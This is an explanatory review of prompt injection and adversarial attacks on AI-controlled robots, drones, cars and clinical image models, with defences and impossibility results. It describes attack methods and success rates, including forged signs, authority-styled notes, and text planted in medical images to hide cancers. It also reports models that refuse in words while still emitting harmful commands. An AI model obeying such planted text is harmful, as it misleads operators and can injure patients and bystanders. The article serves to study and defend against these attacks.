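# Prompt injection and adversarial inputs in AI-controlled machines and other safety-critical systems: attacks, defences and fail-safe design

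## What are prompt injection and adversarial inputs, and why do they matter in machines?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone plants an instruction in material that the model should only read, such as a web page, an email or a sign on a wall, and the model follows it. Adversarial input is a wider term for any text, image or sound crafted to make a model go wrong. At first, both were problems for chatbots and image classifiers. Engineers now use the same kinds of model to plan what robots, vehicles, clinical tools and industrial equipment do, so a crafted input can make a machine move.

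For example, a hospital operator might ask a delivery robot to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The order allows the robot to travel through the public corridor and use its obstacle sensors, but not to enter private offices, record video or go to any other station. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that redirects deliveries to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's actions treats the notice as an update to the order, and the robot drives to Station 103. It hits nobody and stays within the speed limit, so a monitor that checks only for physical danger may approve every step.

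The scenario is a hypothetical one from Chepuri and Srivastava's *AuthGuard-R* (2026). The notice could be malicious, out of date or genuine, and no one can tell which from its text alone. The researchers also ran 240 trials in which they tried to change a mission with planted instructions, using two fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, as planners. The planners went along with the change in 109 of them. No robot moved in these trials, and a stronger model might do better or worse, but the planner's mistake is clearly plausible. They propose a separate check of every action against the operator's signed order.

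### Agents and the models inside them

The hospital robot is an agent, meaning a language or multimodal model connected to tools or machinery so that its output causes actions. (A multimodal model takes in images or sound as well as text.) The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text and encoded images it can process at once. The robot's context window would include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the operator's order, any text the camera has read, retrieved documents and a record of earlier steps.

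The model receives all of this as one sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model software to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A model trained to follow instructions may therefore follow them wherever they appear in the sequence.

Two kinds of model matter most for machines. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can serve as a planner, while conventional software turns its plan into motion. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced this second kind. The researchers wrote each movement as a string of eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, six for the shift and rotation of the arm's tip, and one for the gripper. They then trained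 existing vision-language models to produce these strings as well as ordinary sentences.

The robot could now draw on what the model had learned from the web. For example, when asked for a drink for someone tired, it could work out that an energy drink would suit. But Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that the robot also inherits the language model's known weaknesses, including its vulnerability to prompt injection.

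### Telling the attacks apart

People use the names of these attacks loosely, so it helps to ask who the attacker is, what channel the attack comes through, and which property of the system fails.

| Attack | Who attacks | Through what | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's own input, which the software joins to the developer's instructions | The priority of the developer's instructions |
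| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, often with the user as victim | Web pages, emails, documents, stored memory, tool results | The separation of data from instructions |
| Physical prompt injection | A third party with access to the machine's surroundings | Signs, screens or speech that the machine sees or hears | The same separation, at the camera or microphone |
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own request | The model's rules about what it may do |
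| Adversarial example | Anyone who can alter the input | Changes to an image or sound, often imperceptible | Correct perception |

There is some disagreement about where to draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison, who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In his note *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he objected that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy wrongly classed jailbreaks as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack".

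The distinction matters for machines because a planner could refuse every harmful request from its operator and still follow a sign to the wrong ward. Its rules against causing harm would not stop it, because taking a package to Station 103 looks harmless.

Adversarial examples and physical prompt injection can look alike, since both may involve an odd object in front of a camera. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what the attacker corrupts first. In an adversarial example, the attacker disturbs the pixels, light or sound, so the sensor signal can't be trusted. In physical prompt injection, the machine reads a sign correctly but then treats its words as having authority they never had, so the failure comes after perception. The hospital robot failed in this second way, so better perception would not fix it.

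A list of forbidden phrases cannot define prompt injection, because whether a line is a legitimate command depends on its context. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), mostly Microsoft researchers, give the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a finished report to some address. The line is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The source also matters, because a system's policy may trust a message from a colleague and distrust the same message from a stranger. The researchers add that even a trusted source cannot authorise every action.

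The hospital notice has this ambiguity. If the operator had told the robot to follow posted diversions, Station 103 might have been the right destination.

### From altered photographs to robots

The oldest of these attacks predates modern chatbots by almost a decade. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly, so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples. Networks trained on different data also mislabelled many of the altered images, so the fault did not lie in one badly trained model.

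A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but deliberately worst-case, and attributed the networks' vulnerability to their largely linear response to input. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is a tiny distance from a real one but causes the network to give a wrong answer.

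Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, could instead follow an instruction inside it. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, called this a security exploit and proposed the name, which a Twitter user had already used that May. He based the name on SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats part of a user's entry as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

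In these first cases, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where someone else's model will read it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, running in a browser sidebar, could take instructions from text on a web page that the user could not see. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running a stranger's program, and already expected attackers to hide instructions in images.

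That July, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) did so with both pictures and sound recordings in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, using two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Their attack combined the two lines of research by using an adversarial alteration to deliver an instruction. When the victim asked about a picture, the model described it correctly but also followed the attacker's instruction. Instructions written in the picture as plain text had no effect on either model, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought they might work on models trained to read text in images. That possibility is a concern for robotics, where reading signs is useful.

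RT-2 appeared in the same month, and attacks on robots followed. Chepuri and Srivastava list the main early ones: BadRobot made real robot platforms behave harmfully, RoboPAIR automated the production of jailbreaks for robots, and RIPA injected instructions through visible text, audio and fake sensor readings. By mid-August 2026, Liu and colleagues had collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences. The attacks mostly target perception and the interface that issues actions, while long-term memory and communication between robots have received much less attention. Liu and colleagues note that these counts measure what researchers study, which is not necessarily where the danger lies.

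### The control loop

To see how words on a wall become motion, it helps to go once round the loop that an agent in a machine repeats. Liu and colleagues break it into stages, which run in this order:

task, memory and observation → world state → reasoning → plan → action → condition of the robot → physical world → next observation

At the start of each round, the system has the user's task (deliver medicine to Station 101), its memory, any retrieved documents, and an observation from the cameras and other sensors. From these it forms a world state, which includes where the robot is, which doors are open and who is in the corridor. Internal reasoning then produces a plan, such as "take the lift, turn left, stop at Station 101". The system turns the plan into an action that a controller can execute. The action changes the robot's condition, such as its position and speed, and then the physical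 world. The sensors deliver a new observation, and the loop starts again.

The notice enters as part of the robot's observation, and the camera and text-reading software both work correctly. At most, the robot should record in its world state that a notice here declares Station 101 closed. Instead, the notice's words replace the robot's task. The robot may then carry out every later step correctly and see nothing on its way to Station 103 that contradicts the new plan.

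A vision-language-action model may turn an order into movements without producing a plan that anyone can inspect. In a design that does produce a readable plan, an engineer can compare it with the order, but here there may be only the movements to examine.

The notice is only one route for an attack. Chepuri and Srivastava point to failures at each step where an instruction is handed over: a user gives an ambiguous order, a planner follows a planted instruction, the software between planner and motors turns a vague plan into a more powerful command than the task needs, or a controller executes a valid command at the wrong moment.

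### What changes when the output moves something

When planted text misleads a chatbot, the result is usually a bad answer, which a person may catch before acting on it. People have less chance to catch the error when the model controls a machine. Li and colleagues mention a misapplied surgical tool and a vehicle that ignores a pedestrian. Filtering the model's output cannot undo either of these after it happens.

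Errors also compound. A slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the next decision is based on that view, so the machine can drift further from its intended path over a long task. Some vision-language-action models produce a sequence of movements from a single observation. This makes motion smoother, but one misread image can then cause several wrong movements.

A moving machine also leaves little time for security checks. Brohan and colleagues reported that the largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and issued one to three commands a second. At that rate, a robot travelling at one metre per second covers between a third of a metre and a metre between commands. If a security check adds half a second to each step, the robot travels another half metre before the check can have any effect. Newer designs act at higher rates, which helps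 with control but leaves even less time for checking.

Stopping the machine whenever something looks suspicious can give the attacker what they want. Chepuri and Srivastava cite work in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot at a standstill. NIST would class this as an attack on availability, whereas the diversion to Station 103 is an attack on integrity, because the system pursues the wrong objective. In both cases, the medicine fails to arrive on time. A car that stops unnecessarily in fast traffic could injure someone.

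Functional safety, an engineering discipline that long predates language models, aims to keep physical harm from control-system failures acceptably rare. Much of it relies on a safe state, a condition in which the machine poses no unacceptable danger. For an industrial press, that usually means standing still. The same is probably true of the delivery robot, unless it has stopped in a fire doorway or is carrying an urgent drug. The car in fast traffic may have to keep driving until it can reach a safe state.

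It is hard to guarantee that failures will be acceptably rare when someone is trying to cause them. Szegedy and colleagues showed why with images of handwritten digits. Under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got about half of them right. With changes designed to cause errors, roughly a sixteenth as strong as the noise, classifiers got none right. A system's performance under random disturbances is therefore a poor guide to its performance under deliberate ones, and a failure rate measured in ordinary operation cannot be assumed to hold under attack.

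Designers can place defences at five points around the loop. At the input, filters and detectors check for hostile text, images or sounds before the model processes them. Inside the model, training can make a hostile input less likely to work. Permissions limit which functions, rooms and objects the model can reach, regardless of what is in its context window. An action check compares each proposed step with safety rules or the operator's order before the motors run. Finally, a simpler, verified controller can serve as a fallback, taking over from the model and bringing the machine to a safe state.

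## Why do models obey instructions hidden in data, and can this be fixed in principle?

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the operator's order and the text of any sign as one sequence. The software cuts this sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. An ordinary model has one table entry per token (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025, *ASIDE*), so the word "stop" starts out as the same vector whether the operator typed it or a stranger printed it on a wall. The later layers have to work out from the surrounding text which words are orders.

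Developers put markers around each part of the model's input to show where the user's message or a tool's output begins. In training, the model sees many examples in which it should obey text inside user markers and use text inside tool markers only as information. The model learns this convention, but nothing enforces it. Text inside tool markers must be able to influence the model's output, or the model could not use it at all.

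Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak the convention is. They built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role, such as user or tool, the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool markers. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76–88% that this was user text, because the style of the writing outweighed the markers.

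The probe readings also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text, and 70% when it scored highest. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the roles better.

### Words in pictures

Text can also reach a vision-language model through images. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and an adapter converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside typed words. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes this as the typical design and presents the hypothesis that models read text in images with a separate set of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the sequence to another.

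Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, instead found a large overlap between the heads that two small models use to transcribe text in images and those they use to copy typed text. When the heads were ranked by their role in each task, an average of 73% of the top 20 were the same. Disabling the top 20 copying heads in one model raised its transcription error from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is perfect. The effect was smaller in the newer model. These models therefore seem to process a word on a sign with many of the same heads as a typed word.

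Models handle text in images more like typed text when the print is clear. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared questions shown as images with the same questions as typed text. One strong model scored 3.1 points lower on the images overall and 9.2 points lower when the text imitated brush handwriting, but the gap almost vanished with large, standard type.

Still, a model that can read an instruction in an image does not always follow it. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), models nearly always followed a single instruction, whether it was typed or shown in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, they usually followed the typed one. This gives the delivery robot some protection, since its typed order names Station 101. The protection is probably weaker against a notice that adds a fact without contradicting the order, such as that Station 101 has closed.

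### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. For example, a hospital program that looks up a patient by name sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, so it compares whatever text the name contains with stored names and never runs that text as a command.

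A language model has no step that fixes the command before the data arrives. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that a model only ever predicts the "next token" from all the text so far. A developer can add a line that labels what follows as data, but that line is just more text that affects the prediction. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls the comparison between the two dangerous because it can lead developers to rely on the wrong kind of fix.

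David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they should instead limit the damage it can do when someone fools it. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool.

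Two theoretical papers try to prove this. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible as long as instructions and data share one vector space and nothing enforces a boundary between them. It compares the model to a computer that keeps programs and data in the same memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the narrower claim that if a model learns to tell commands from data by their content alone, an attacker can find content that has a nonzero chance of fooling it.

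Neither result rules out a very small probability. The comparison with computer memory also offers some hope, because engineers made shared memory much safer by marking some regions as non-executable.

### Signs a machine has to obey

A robot could avoid physical prompt injection by ignoring all text in its surroundings, but roboticists want it to read signs. *SignNav* (2026) trains robots to find their way around large buildings by following signs. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that uses a vision-language model to decide where not to step. The researchers digitally removed the explicit instructions from photographs of signs, leaving only general labels such as "DANGER". The model still identified which ground to avoid from the label and the visible barriers. A filter that looks for instructions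 would have found none in these signs, even though their text rightly affected the route.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of three identical signs that tell a car to turn right. One guides it around a roadblock, one belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the journey, and one sends it over a cliff. The car would hit the roadblock if it ignored all three signs, and go over the cliff if it obeyed them all.

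The researchers tested seven now-superseded models as planners. Most could read text in an image well, but none reliably followed the helpful notices and ignored the rest. GPT-4o followed 65% of helpful notices and 8% of misleading ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading notices but only about 4% of the helpful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed slightly more misleading notices than helpful ones.

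### The argument from context

If the same words can be a proper instruction in one place and an attack in another, perfect separation of instructions from data would not settle which to obey. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, build a general argument on this. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

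1. Whether an agent should act on a request depends on who sent it, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what it asks for and who authorised it.
2. A useful agent must rely on some claims from outside. For example, an email may ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. If that is true, an agent that ignores the email has failed.
3. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.
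4. The agent cannot check every such claim before it decides, so some false claims look exactly like true ones.
5. An agent that receives the same information in two cases must treat them the same way. It will therefore act on some false claims or reject some true ones.

If a genuine request and an attack look identical to the agent, it will act on each with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be ½ or more. A more intelligent model does no better if it has the same information.

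If the delivery robot follows notices that close a station one time in ten, it obeys 10% of the forged notices and ignores 90% of the genuine ones. A designer might well accept this if a late package does less harm than a package in the wrong ward. The theorem does not establish which error is worse or how often anyone forges a notice.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove such identical cases exist in every system. If the robot can ask the hospital's dispatch system whether Station 101 is closed, a forged notice no longer looks the same as a genuine one. They reply that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them. Their reply is convincing for an assistant that handles email from strangers. But a robot that makes a few kinds of delivery in one building depends on far fewer facts, and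 its operator could probably arrange to check most of them.

Their main experiment tested an assistant without such checks. An attacking model wrote emails claiming approval that the user had never given, and revised them after each failure. The email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Emails from the researchers' standard test set, which were not tailored to this assistant, succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, the assistant's instructions were not to ask the user before sending a reply it judged appropriate. An assistant that could ask would probably have done much better.

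### The defence trilemma

Another impossibility result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a wrapper of a certain kind will always let something through.

Let X be the space of all possible prompts, and let f(x) be a score for how unsafe the model's behaviour is on prompt x. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper D replaces each prompt x with a prompt D(x). The theorem assumes that X is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and that distinct points in it can be separated (the Hausdorff condition). It also assumes that f is continuous, and that some prompts score below τ and some above. Under these assumptions, no wrapper can have all of these properties:

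- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

Suppose, for example, that the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Since it is continuous, it cannot jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The general proof works the same way. The safe region has no gap around it, so a continuous wrapper that leaves the whole region unchanged must also leave some point on its edge unchanged.

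The result depends on each condition. A wrapper that turns every number of 0.5 or more into 0 makes everything safe but is not continuous. A wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same harmless one is continuous and complete but useless. If safe and unsafe prompts formed two separate groups, a wrapper could leave the safe prompts unchanged and replace all the unsafe ones.

The theorem does not cover the many real filters that make this kind of jump because they either block a prompt or let it through. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude changes to the model's training or architecture, filters on its output, and human review. Even within the theorem's scope, the prompt that gets through is exactly at the threshold, so the failure is harmless if the designer sets the threshold where the model gives a polite refusal.

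They do prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts can stay unsafe. This result requires the unsafe score to rise steeply near the edge compared with how far the wrapper can lower it. In a simulation on 82 measured points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the theorem predicted that three would stay unsafe under one smooth wrapper, and all three did. Wrappers that could jump far enough left no unsafe points.

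Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, so no continuous path connects one prompt to another. Bhatt and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, because a wrapper that replaces an attack with a harmless prompt is meant to do this.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that a smooth rewriting filter is a complete defence. But it has little bearing on the hospital robot, because the score f(x) depends only on the prompt, while the danger of the notice depends on whether Station 101 is really closed.

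### Could failures become rare enough?

Engineers can use an imperfect model if its remaining failures are rare enough for the job. Training models to give some instructions priority over others might achieve this. Zverev and colleagues instead change the model's architecture to give it something like a separate channel for data. Their method, ASIDE, keeps the usual vector for a token in an instruction but rotates it by 90 degrees when the token appears in data. The surrounding software labels which tokens are data, so an attacker cannot change the label through clever wording.

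The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, with no attacks in the training examples. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder one. When they gave planted instructions the unrotated vectors, the attacks succeeded almost twice as often, so the rotation helped.

In one of the rotated models, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the first layer, yet planted instructions still sometimes worked. A clear label was evidently not enough here, although Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to models misperceiving whose text they are reading. These were small models without safety training, so current commercial models may well do better.

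Even a 4.9% attack success rate is high for a machine that can hurt people. An attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Low rates on familiar attacks can also be misleading. In tests by Ye and colleagues, most agents uploaded a private file in no more than 2% of trials when given standard planted commands. A new kind of planted text raised this to 56–70%.

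ASIDE also needs someone to decide in advance what counts as data. If everything from the camera is labelled as data, a robot that never follows instructions in data will ignore the sign at a roadblock. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the harder remaining task of finding the instructions within the data and deciding which to follow. It lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

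Some of the better evidence for optimism comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. They gave email assistants 100 threads in which a colleague made one permitted request and one that the user had not authorised. None of the threads contained an attack. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear limits can therefore prevent many such mistakes, but the test did not include anyone forging the user's approval.

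Chang, Xue and colleagues also got good results by dividing the work among three models. The first lists the instructions visible in a scene, the second judges whether they should override the user's order, and the third makes the plan. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97% of helpful notices and still none of the misleading ones. Five of the other six models followed at least 90% of the helpful notices, while DeepSeek-VL followed only 38%.

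However, the judging model could often tell the notices apart by their content, because the helpful ones were things like copyright warnings and the misleading ones called for unsafe or unrelated actions. Content would not help it detect a forged notice that a microwave was out of use, because a genuine notice would have the same content. To detect the forgery, the system needs evidence that the attacker cannot create or change, such as a maintenance record, and software outside the model that enforces the check.

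## What have attacks on robots, vehicles and medical systems achieved?

Researchers have used planted text to mislead models that land simulated drones, steer small vehicles, plan for robot arms, read medical images and run devices in the home. Success rates range from zero to over 90%, but success in some tests meant only that a model gave the wrong answer about a photograph, while in others it meant that a simulated drone landed on the wrong roof.

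Liu and colleagues recommend reporting two rates separately. The planning-level rate is the share of trials in which the model's plan serves the attacker's goal. The execution-level rate is the share in which the attacker's intended physical outcome occurs. Suppose someone puts up a forged notice in 100 trials of the hospital delivery robot. If the planner changes the destination to Station 103 in 60 trials, but the package gets there in only 45, the planning-level rate is 60% and the execution-level rate is 45%. A locked door or a monitor might have stopped the other 15 deliveries. Most published figures are closer to the planning-level rate.

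A success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as which model does the planning. A black-box attacker can only give the system inputs and watch what it does. Black-box attacks are often weaker, but far more people can try them.

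### Jailbroken robots

The early attacks on robots run by language models were mostly jailbreaks. Two of these, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, were tested on real robots as well as in simulation.

Huang and colleagues explain that jailbreaks designed for chatbots often failed on robots. A chatbot jailbreak only has to make the model write something forbidden, but a robot jailbreak must also make it produce commands that the robot's software can run. Many of the harmful plans contained logical errors or called functions that did not exist. This protection is probably temporary, because models have become much better at writing working code.

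BadRobot also found that a model could refuse a harmful request in words and still output the commands to carry it out. A developer who checked only the model's verbal replies would have thought the robot was safe.

### Vehicles and drones

Someone who is not a robot's user can attack it by putting up a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs against three systems that rely on a vision-language model. One chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one decides whether a car should proceed, stop or turn, and one tells a drone which car to follow. Each system ran on either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model.

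The attacker could place text in the camera's view and query the model beforehand. They knew the task and the system prompt, but could not see the model's weights or touch the vehicle. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o on 72.8% of images in the landing task, 81.8% in driving and 92.0% in tracking. (The paper's introduction gives up to 95.5% for tracking, but the highest rate in its results is 92.5%, for InternVL.) The researchers had used these images to develop the signs. The rates for GPT-4o were almost the same on new images, so an attacker would not need to know exactly what the camera will see.

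InternVL was harder to mislead, with attack success rates of 51–67% on new images, and it would have made some of those errors without the attack. In the driving task, it gave the attacker's preferred answer for 33% of new images with no sign in view, which already makes it unfit to drive, and for 51% with the sign.

Plain signs, the kind a casual attacker might make, often failed, but their success depended heavily on the task. In two examples, someone held up a sign telling the car to go while pedestrians were crossing, and GPT-4o correctly decided to stop. When the researchers gave their signs a plain design, the success rate against GPT-4o fell to 25.5% in the landing task, but only to 86.5% in the tracking task.

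Two further tests came closer to a working machine. In one, a drone in a flight simulator had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it. This is an execution-level result, though only in simulation.

The other test used a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o produced a command to drive forward in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign to one side. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. Burbano and colleagues calculated these rates from the models' responses to photographs from the vehicle's camera, so they are not counts of collisions. A full-size car would probably also have emergency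 braking that does not depend on the model.

In one case, GPT-4o generated a warning that the vehicle might hit something if it moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Like the hospital robot's planner, it read the sign correctly but gave it too much weight. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. In the tests by Chang, Xue and colleagues, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading notices, but nobody had tuned them to deceive it.

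### Robot arms

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, considered an attacker who can only leave a printed note on a table. They photographed a real robot arm's workspace, which contained three baskets and some plastic fruit and vegetables. Then they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B to plan how the arm should sort the food. They never moved the arm, and counted an attack as successful if the model's plan named the item and basket that the attacker wanted.

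The researchers tried 20 hostile notes and one friendly one, with three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command. They repeated each combination ten times on each model, 5,670 trials in all. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini and 5.0% with Qwen. The friendly note never produced the wrong plan.

Success rates varied widely between notes. Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never worked on any model. Those presented as coming from someone in authority worked in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command, but only 6–13% on Qwen. The overall figure of 27% for GPT-4o is a poor guide to a competent attacker's chances, because such an attacker would not choose a note at random. The most effective note had an average success rate of 80% across the three models.

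A more detailed command from the operator did not help. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the command spelled out the sorting rule, compared with 21% when it simply said to put a fruit in the blue basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gave the hostile notes something to overwrite. If so, a longer, more careful command might not protect the delivery robot either.

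Each plan came with a short explanation, which allowed the researchers to break the attack success rate into two parts:

attack success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it obeys

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and obeyed it in 76.7% of those, so it did both in about 27% of all trials. For Qwen, the rates were 24.2% and 20.7%, or about 5% of all trials. Gemini mentioned the note more often than GPT-4o, in 52% of trials, but obeyed it less often once it had, in 56% of those. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the accompanying explanation mentioned the note.

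Qwen did better on both parts, but only the second result is a clear advantage, because a robot that rarely notices text will also miss genuine warnings.

### Robot teams

In LLaMAR, a system for controlling teams of robots, a single call to a language model chooses the next action for every robot. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, attacked this system in a simulated kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini as its language model. In the main test, the robots had to put food in a fridge, while the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

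The attacker either altered the robot's task or planted text in its surroundings. The researchers simulated planted text by inserting it directly into the robot's observations, as if its camera had read a notice. They regard their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera might misread the notice.

The first tests used a single robot. In 80 runs, it carried out at least part of the attacker's goal 54 times. In ten of those 54 runs it also finished its assigned task, so a supervisor who checked only that the food had reached the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

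Attacks with more steps were harder to sustain. When the attack text came through the robot's observations, the robot completed an average of 63% of the steps in a two-step goal (breaking the mug and egg), but only 15% of the steps in a four-step goal (shutting a knife in a microwave).

The researchers then tested a team of two robots, Alice and Bob. Bob carried out harmful actions in all five runs when they planted text only in Alice's observations, but Alice never did when they planted it only in Bob's. The shared prompt listed Alice's observations before Bob's, and the misbehaviour spread only to robots later in the list.

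The planner also tended to give Bob the destructive tasks while Alice kept loading the fridge. Bob averaged 2.0 harmful actions per run, compared with 0.6 for Alice. Anyone investigating the broken mug would probably start with Bob, whose observations contained nothing suspicious.

A simple design change, giving each robot its own model call, reduced the spread. When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the test with Alice as the target, Bob misbehaved in three of five runs under the original design and in none of five with separate calls. The robots still shared a planner, which put harmful steps on Bob's list of subtasks in three of the five runs with separate calls, but Bob ignored those steps and kept to the original order.

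Separate calls did not protect Alice, who still followed the text in her own observations. The robots still shared a memory, and an attack tailored to it made Bob break the egg in one of five runs. With so few runs, a difference between three in five and none in five could be chance. It is plausible, though, that keeping one robot's observations out of another's prompt would help.

### Medical images, surgery and advice

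The clinical studies tested models that advise people, so a wrong answer would cause harm only if a clinician or patient accepted it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The attacker, who might work at an outside imaging provider, could alter the image or the accompanying request before it reached the model. The planted text was meant to make the model report a healthy organ.

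The researchers ran 594 simulated attacks on four models and measured how often each model missed the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the text was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily. This made little difference to how well the attack worked on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective on the two Claude models. All four models, which date from 2024 or earlier, also missed many cancers when they were not under attack, so none was ready to make diagnoses alone.

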